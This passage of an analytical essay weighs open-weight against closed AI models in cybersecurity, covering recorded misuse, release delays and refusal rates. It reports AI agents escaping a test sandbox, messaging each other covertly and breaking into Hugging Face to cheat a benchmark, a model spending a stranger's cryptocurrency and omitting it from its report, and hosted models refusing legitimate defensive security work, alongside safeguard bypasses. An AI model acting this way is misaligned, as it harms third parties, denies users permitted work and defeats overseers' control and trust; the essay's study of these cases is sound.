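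Post-training can also add hacking ability. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, so filtering its pretraining data might not have prevented them. Cyber training improved gpt-oss's hacking ability only slightly, which suggests that the effect depends on the model and the training method. Developers of strong open coding models cannot yet rely on filtering to keep those models from helping attackers.

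## Recorded misuse and defensive use

The harm from open models depends partly on how much attackers use them. The detailed public cases from 2025 and 2026 are nearly all cyberattacks, and many involve closed models. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whose staff then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate.

### Gaps in the record

Closed developers can publish reports on customers they catch using their models for espionage or theft, but nobody receives a log when an attacker runs downloaded weights on a private machine. Victims can still see an attack on their own systems, though they usually can't tell which model the attacker used. A warning quoted by Axios that such an attacker has "zero visibility to any provider or defender" is therefore too strong.

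The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of harm. Suppose 1,000 criminals use hosted models and 1,000 use downloaded ones. If developers catch 30% of the first group and researchers discover 1% of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases with hosted models and 10 with downloaded ones, even though misuse was equally common.

Some cases fit in neither group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them, because their code had typical features of model output, such as tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google does not believe the model was Gemini, but it does not identify which model was used.

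The companies that publish these cases also have commercial interests. Security companies sell more protection when AI attacks look alarming, and closed developers can present each account they shut down as proof that hosting a model lets them control misuse.

### Attacks with open-weight models

The most detailed case comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which discovered a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent program and sent it orders through Telegram. In one session in May 2026, the agent searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded attack code that others had published, and tried it. When the first attempt failed, the agent compared ten families of products and switched to a more widely used one.

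The second attempt failed too. The agent found about 25,000 Chinese systems running the product, sampled about 100 and probed about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but none had the settings the attack required. The hacker did more damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, which seems high for a search that probed about 40 systems. It also says the attacks only narrowly failed, since targets with weaker settings would have been exposed. In response to an order, the agent then started a file server that put the hacker's tools, target lists and session logs on the open internet. Without that accident, Unit 42 would probably have learned much less about the operation.

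This case is better evidence about a permissive hosted service than about the release of weights, because the hacker's agent used DeepSeek's own hosted service and did not need the published weights. DeepSeek could in principle have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI did both with an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek for its weak safeguards, though its low price could also explain the choice.

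State-linked groups may be using open models on a larger scale. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware, according to OODA Loop. CybersecAsia reports that these groups wanted Western models but found their safeguards too much work to bypass, and that they preferred DeepSeek to Kimi K3 because Kimi K3 cost too much to use widely.

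This is the strongest sign that open-weight models have increased the number of attacks, but TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The groups might also have expanded for other reasons, such as new orders or more staff. A count of attacks does not show how many succeeded. A group can also use DeepSeek through its hosted service, as in the Zhuhai case, without downloading anything.

Criminals can also exploit models that other people run. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an agent that hijacks models that their owners have left exposed and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. If the exposed model is a private copy of an open one, the open model's developer will not see the misuse.

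Fraud is even harder to trace, because the victim may see only a convincing email. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals could run GLM-5.2 themselves to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, instead of buying malicious models or stolen access as they did before. Bass was describing a possibility, not a documented case.

### Attacks with closed models

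The most advanced recorded campaign by human attackers used a closed model. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign*, Claude scouted the targets, wrote exploits, collected credentials and extracted data. Palo Alto Networks (2025) notes that the group relied on common hacking tools and that a person decided when to move from one phase to the next. Claude's main contribution was coordinating the tools and doing most of the work between those decisions.

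Google's records show more ordinary uses of Gemini. An Iranian group looked up official email addresses and researched possible business partners so that it could approach targets with a believable story, and a North Korean group profiled valuable targets (Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*). Another North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Google says that attackers, like other users, mostly ask models for research and help with problems. It also found that AI had not given propaganda campaigns any breakthrough abilities.

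Attackers have also built closed models into malware. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. If the malware had used the attacker's own copy of a model's weights, Google could not have cut off its access to the model.

Account bans are only a partial defence. Google also describes services that automatically register accounts and resell anonymous access to premium models. Cisco Talos, another security research team, claims in a post on refusals that state groups moved to self-hosted models after closed developers banned them, but it gives no source.

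The recorded cases do not show that open-weight models have enabled worse attacks than closed ones. This is only weak reassurance, because the attackers most likely to run weights privately are also the least likely to appear in reports.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. It turned off many safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents on isolated virtual computers. The agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages.

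The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave one another messages on the package server and use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but they decide not to stop the test. |
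| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the server offline after an outage, repairs it and resumes testing. |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and find 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack. |
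| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |

The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, and they guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

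An internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage to customers was small. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the benchmark. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions achieved nothing and that the agents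 ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but in the later timeline the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

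### Why the defenders used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face noticed the attack partly because it used language models to sort security alerts. It then wanted AI agents to analyse the attacker's logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands and code. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

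Hugging Face later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact, but only Hugging Face has said that refusals forced the switch.

The agents reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. GLM-5.2 also helped decode most of the attacker's disguised code. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company's business depends on open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

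Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, but does not say by how long. The refusals interrupted the log analysis, and Hugging Face does not suggest that they kept the attacker in its systems longer.

Hugging Face also did not want to send another company the stolen credentials referred to in the logs. Running GLM-5.2 locally avoided this, which a hosted model could not have done even if it never refused a request.

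### Evidence for both sides

Supporters of open weights can point out that the attacker was a closed model. OpenAI had kept the main model's weights private and never planned to release it, but this did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI models have caused harm without a human attacker in other cases too. In *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took private records. Another model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

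Supporters of closed models can reply that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that hosting makes possible. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring, which it improved after studying the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse.

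OpenAI could also contain the model afterwards by deactivating it and encrypting its weights. These steps would have achieved little if the weights had been public.

The incident also shows why attacks with downloaded weights may go unrecorded. On 16 July, Hugging Face had thousands of the attacker's actions in its logs but still could not tell whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It found out only because OpenAI had its own records. If a small company's private copy of an open model had escaped in the same way, the victim might never have identified the model.

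A legal duty to report incidents could make the record depend less on what companies choose to publish. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require reports of certain serious events, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, notes this limit. An attack that began during a benchmark test might therefore be exempt from reporting.

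The defenders' experience is good evidence for publishing capable weights, but not necessarily the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, but could still analyse an attack by a stronger model. A policy of releasing open models some months behind the best closed ones would have given Hugging Face what it needed. Under a ban on Chinese models, the company might not have had a suitable model, since it turned to GLM-5.2 only after trying American ones, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out.

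### How often models refuse security work

Commey wrote that nobody had measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) partly measured this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 conversations from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate.

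| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| For help making a system more secure | 43.8% |
| For help analysing malware | 34.3% |
| For help responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| For help analysing logs | 0% |

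The students had no log-analysis requests refused, while Hugging Face had many refused, probably because its logs contained working attack code. Refusals seem to depend more on the content of a request than on the kind of task.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

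Some of the more striking results come from very few conversations. For example, the models refused half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

A refusal costs a person little if rewording the question solves the problem. It can do more harm to an automated agent that needs many answers in a row. If each of ten requests had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be 73%:

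1 − 0.878¹⁰ = 0.73

Refusals are not really independent, because they cluster around similar requests. An agent studying malware would meet many more than one reading ordinary logs.

The study counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the rate of outright refusals was below 12.2%. The models it tested date from 2024. Newer models may judge context better, but their developers have also added stricter cyber safeguards. No one appears to have published a comparable figure for the closed models of 2026.

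Recent evidence consists mainly of individual accounts. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete a security review of his team's own open-source software, so the team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. He adds that several security officers have complained to him about similar refusals. Such accounts do not show how common the problem is, because Ng campaigns for open models and people whose requests are not refused have little reason to report it.

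### Ways to reduce refusals

Closed developers could refuse fewer defensive requests without releasing their weights. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content. A developer would weigh how much the answer could help an attack against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The developer would not have to rely on users' stated intentions, but would still treat an attacker and a defender the same way if they needed the same answer.

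Developers can also approve trusted users in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for security teams only after the attack, too late for the first investigation. Such programmes can leave people out. Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence.

Cisco Talos suggests that organisations keep using hosted models for most work and automatically send refused requests to an unrestricted model under their own control. Hugging Face could improvise this because its business is hosting open models. Most security teams would have to set it up before an attack, and they may lack the chips and expertise to run a large model. They could rent a dedicated copy from a hosting company, but Cisco Talos warns that this capacity is often scarce, and shared servers may bring back the same restrictions.

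## What happened when developers held models back

Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights about four weeks before the attack. Developers and governments have delayed or restricted several other models, so defenders don't always have a capable one available. Judging each restriction requires knowing what it covered and why, how long it lasted, who obtained an equivalent in the meantime, and what work had to wait.

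| Episode | Restriction | Length | Nearest equivalent | Work that had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No weights for the largest version | 9 months | A replica after 6 months | Research on the largest version |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights for approved researchers only | About a week, until a leak | The leaked weights | Commercial products |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hosted access for chosen organisations | Still in force for Mythos 5.1 | GLM-5.3 after 20 weeks, on one test of exploits | Security work outside the programme |
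| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US order against foreign access, which led to a full shutdown | 18 days | Older models, for the flaws that prompted the order | All work using either model |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | No weights | 11 days | Stronger closed models | Private use and fine-tuning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No release | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Work that needed the new version |

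### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, warning that people could use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the largest, at 1.5 billion weights. Commey calls this staged release the standard example of using time as a policy tool. Two graduate students at Brown University had published a replica of the largest version in August, so OpenAI kept it scarce for only about six months.

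OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could be because the staged release gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

Meta's restriction on LLaMA in 2023 failed much sooner, when someone leaked the weights about a week after the announcement. By mid-March a programmer had published llama.cpp, which could run the model on a laptop. But the leak did not give anyone legal permission to use LLaMA in a product, so law-abiding companies had to wait until July, when Meta released Llama 2 with a licence for commercial use.

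### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through Anthropic or large cloud services, so they had no copy of the weights to leak.

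Anthropic said it held the model back because it was so good at cybersecurity that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the public, according to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was two to three months ahead. These results support Anthropic's claim that its model was unusually strong at building attacks.

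The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

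### Who had to wait for Mythos

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need tools this capable. The roughly 200 partners were at most 0.2% of that group. But Anthropic also estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the programme protected many more people than the number of partners suggests.

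In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later, it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. To avoid the problem, Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many harmless security requests along with dangerous ones. Programmers and other ordinary users therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and security teams outside the programme still could not use its full abilities. The later Mythos 5.1 is also limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

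In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 12 weeks later, which was 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In its own tests, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. Z.ai was only one company, and Mythos 5 was stronger by then, but defenders had less time than Anthropic expected. They had 20 weeks, four fewer than the 24 that Landolt and colleagues had calculated would be best.

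### How much defenders repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part of the work was checking, reporting and repairing them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. On the same date, a dashboard quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs.

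Developers had repaired 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* instead compares the 97 repairs with the 10,000 findings, which gives about 1%. But the 10,000 include flaws that partners found in their own software, while the dashboard covers only open-source projects. Neither percentage includes repairs that partners made to their own products.

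Six weeks is a short time for volunteers to repair software, and some had probably received their reports only days earlier. Even so, progress was slow compared with the repair rate that Commey assumed, which would have fixed about 14% by 22 May if Anthropic had sent the reports at an even pace. A published patch also doesn't meet Commey's condition for a useful head start, because it protects users only once they install it. Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.3 for another three months, so many more repairs may still have been made in time.

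Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic asks the public to trust its figures without giving details. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws private, but it could publish repair times and false-alarm rates without helping attackers.

### Could older open models find the same flaws?

The accounts of two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc, do not support the argument in R Street Institute's *Model Panic* that the restriction failed within weeks. *Model Panic* reports that the companies achieved comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. If that were right, attackers could have done the same, and Project Glasswing would have given its members little advantage.

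In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes tests in which AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had already made public, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open. One flaw was in a function in the FreeBSD operating system that copied network data into a space with about 96 bytes left, without checking that the data would fit. All eight models detected this flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

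A subtler flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. To find it, a model had to work out what happens when certain numbers become too large for the computer to compare correctly. Only gpt-oss-120b produced the full explanation, and one model classified the code as secure.

In these tests, the models had to recognise a flaw in a short passage that someone had already selected. Fort states that the tests did not measure whether a model could search a whole program unaided. Most of the models were also poor at recognising safe code. When AISLE showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, only gpt-oss-120b accepted the repair every time, and three of the others reported a flaw every time.

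False alarms matter much more in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain serious flaws. A model that finds all five but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others will produce about 500 false reports. Someone has to check every report, unless the model can prove a flaw is real by building a working attack.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested only closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc chose the file that contained each flaw, and the model then divided the file into sections for separate agents to inspect. Both models found the flaws in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in two other programs.

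Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the harder task of examining a whole file at once, with eight attempts per model at each flaw. A model named the right function as its main finding in only one of the 40 attempts on OpenBSD, where it still missed part of the explanation, and in two of the 40 on FreeBSD. The results improved greatly when Semgrep supplied just the flawed function, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

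The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* goes too far the other way in saying the models still mostly fail at this easier task. Semgrep's detailed results show that the leading closed models did well on the FreeBSD flaw, although they left out some of the mechanism.

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all of Vidoc's attempts but in none of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Much of this difference is probably because Vidoc split the file into sections. That supports Fort's main argument that the software and expertise around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Since mid-2025, AISLE had been using a mix of models that included Anthropic's to find new flaws in widely used software, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL. In a later post, AISLE cites public security records as evidence that such work never depended on Mythos.

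Skilled defenders and attackers could therefore find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. But the tests do not show that an older open model could search an operating system and find these particular flaws without help, or that one could build the attacks. Anthropic's model split its FreeBSD attack across 15 network requests because the whole attack would not fit in one. None of the models AISLE tested suggested this. Some proposed other methods, but AISLE did not run them.

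All three companies sell security tools. AISLE and Vidoc benefit if customers believe a good system matters more than access to Mythos. Semgrep's product selects suspicious code for a model to examine, which is the approach its own test results support.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that led it to shut down both models for everyone. The letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

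Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. On this evidence, the order did not keep any dangerous ability out of public reach, because anyone could already download a model that had it.

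Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, so the public record is largely the company's account. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else someone could do with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and that nobody had yet found a general way to bypass the safeguards.

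On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. DW reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government.

The filter had a lasting drawback, because it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 performed worse than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic could probably have trained the filter while the model was still running. If so, the only benefit of the suspension itself was any harm it prevented during those 18 days, which nobody has measured.

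R Street argues that the order also helped Chinese developers. It says Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, but CAISI dates the release to 16 June. The later date fits better with a 25 June Axios report that the model came out the previous week, though Z.ai may have announced the model before publishing its weights. Either way, Z.ai must have trained the model before the order. The shutdown may have brought GLM-5.2 more attention and customers, but a strong new model would have attracted users anyway.

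Brooks warned about the harm from depending on one supplier, but that harm was limited in this case. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and few could have built much around Fable 5 because it had been on sale for only three days. A shutdown after a year of use would have done far more damage.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks to do safety work. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. noze reports that Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early.

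The delay had a smaller effect than the Mythos restriction. Customers could already pay to use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though Z.ai kept the most sensitive security functions for verified users. People who wanted to run the model privately or fine-tune it had to wait 11 days. By 2 September, they had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times and one compressed version about 75,000 times.

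The delay mattered mainly for attackers who needed the weights, because closed models were already better at building exploits. It was too short for most defenders to act, given the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allow for installing a patch.

Z.ai also opened a public register of flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the total at 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. noze read the register on 18 August and gives a breakdown:

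| Entries in the register | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details public | 53 | 2% |
| Details still under embargo | 2,383 | 98% |
| Critical or high severity | 1,097 | 45% |
| Submitted by the company Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56% |

Two university laboratories and another security company submitted many of the rest. The total therefore reflects the work of several teams over an unstated period, not what GLM-5.3 found by itself in August. It also does not measure how much better GLM-5.3 was than earlier models, because the register does not compare them on the same code with the same budget.

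The 53 public entries also cannot be compared with Anthropic's 1,596, because Anthropic counted flaws it had privately reported to maintainers, while Z.ai's 53 are flaws whose details anyone can read. Researchers usually keep a flaw's details private until maintainers have fixed it, so many of the other 2,383 were probably still unfixed a week before Z.ai published the weights. Anyone who then downloaded GLM-5.3 could have looked for the same flaws.

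The delay did little for the model's safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues bypassed with simple techniques. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. Z.ai kept some influence over large hosts through its licence, which requires any hosting business whose group earns more than $10 billion a year to pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially. This could make a big cloud company more careful, but it does not affect someone running a private copy.

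### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

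OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October the release was originally planned. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they lost only the improvement between versions. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall on 17 November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Those weeks are probably close to the most that customers lost from the decision. If OpenAI had always intended to release GPT-6.2 in November, the cancellation removed one intermediate product without delaying the next. If its staff had to repair GPT-6.1's faults first, that work may have delayed GPT-6.2. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but outsiders can't tell by how much unless it publishes its original schedule for GPT-6.2.

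This case also differs from the others in its purpose. OpenAI was worried about how the model behaved, so a delay could remove the danger if the company fixed the fault. Delaying a model like Mythos does not make it less useful to attackers, and helps only if other people use the time to repair their software.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to stop making its models more capable, or delay releasing them, if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that commitment in February 2026, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that pausing alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on.

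Kaplan's reason goes further than Gan's model of the race between labs. In that model, one lab slowing down alone still achieves about 27% of the joint safety benefit, though this is a small gain for a company that might lose its market.

Two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. This put its business at much less risk than a pause would have, because it kept developing new models and charged partners for use beyond their free credits. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic was willing to delay access to a finished model but not to fall behind in developing the next one.

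In Qi's theory of why companies release too early, two companies improve their models over time, and whichever releases first wins more customers. Each therefore has a reason to release slightly before the other, even though both models would be safer if they waited. A voluntary promise to wait can hold in this theory if each company can see whether the other is keeping it.

In the same theory, a compulsory waiting period makes things worse. Suppose both companies would release after 12 months of work, but the government requires a finished model to wait three months before release. The companies will submit their models after nine months to keep their place in the market. Customers get the models on the same date, but the companies have spent three months less working on them. Qi finds that a minimum safety standard works better, because a company cannot meet it by submitting an unfinished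 model sooner.

Qi's argument assumes that a company stops improving a model after submitting it. But Z.ai said it was working on GLM-5.3's safeguards while the model's release was delayed. Qi also assumes that a more developed model causes less harm. That assumption fits an unreliable product, or a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but Mythos was dangerous because it was so capable.

### Why these cases cannot prove an effect

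None of the developers stopped research, so these cases do not show how a pause would affect frontier progress. Anthropic had Mythos 5 ready nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in between. Holding back a release could still slow research indirectly. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Nobody outside the company knows what those staff would otherwise have produced.

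A small slowdown would also be hard to see in test scores. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend, and that range is so wide that the same method could not detect a three-week delay.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even when the effect is large. Suppose successful cyberattacks rise by 20% after Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3. If they would have risen by 40% without the repairs made by Project Glasswing's members, the programme prevented half of the increase, though critics could still say it had failed. If attacks did not rise at all, the repairs might have worked, or attackers might have had little use for the model. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without the repairs.

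The June suspension comes closest to a natural experiment on follow-on work. It was sudden, affected one company's newest models, and ended on a known date. Researchers could compare programmers who had started using Fable 5 with similar programmers who used GPT-5.5, and see whether their output diverged on 12 June and converged again in July. The study would have to be large, because Fable 5's users had only three days to get used to it and could fall back on Opus 4.8.

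Researchers could test whether early access sped up repairs by comparing Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners, who had access from April, with the 150 organisations that joined in June. If the early group repaired many more serious flaws in April and May than the later group, early access probably helped. Because Anthropic chose the members, researchers would need to check that the two groups had been repairing flaws at similar rates before April, and to account for how much each organisation spent looking for flaws.
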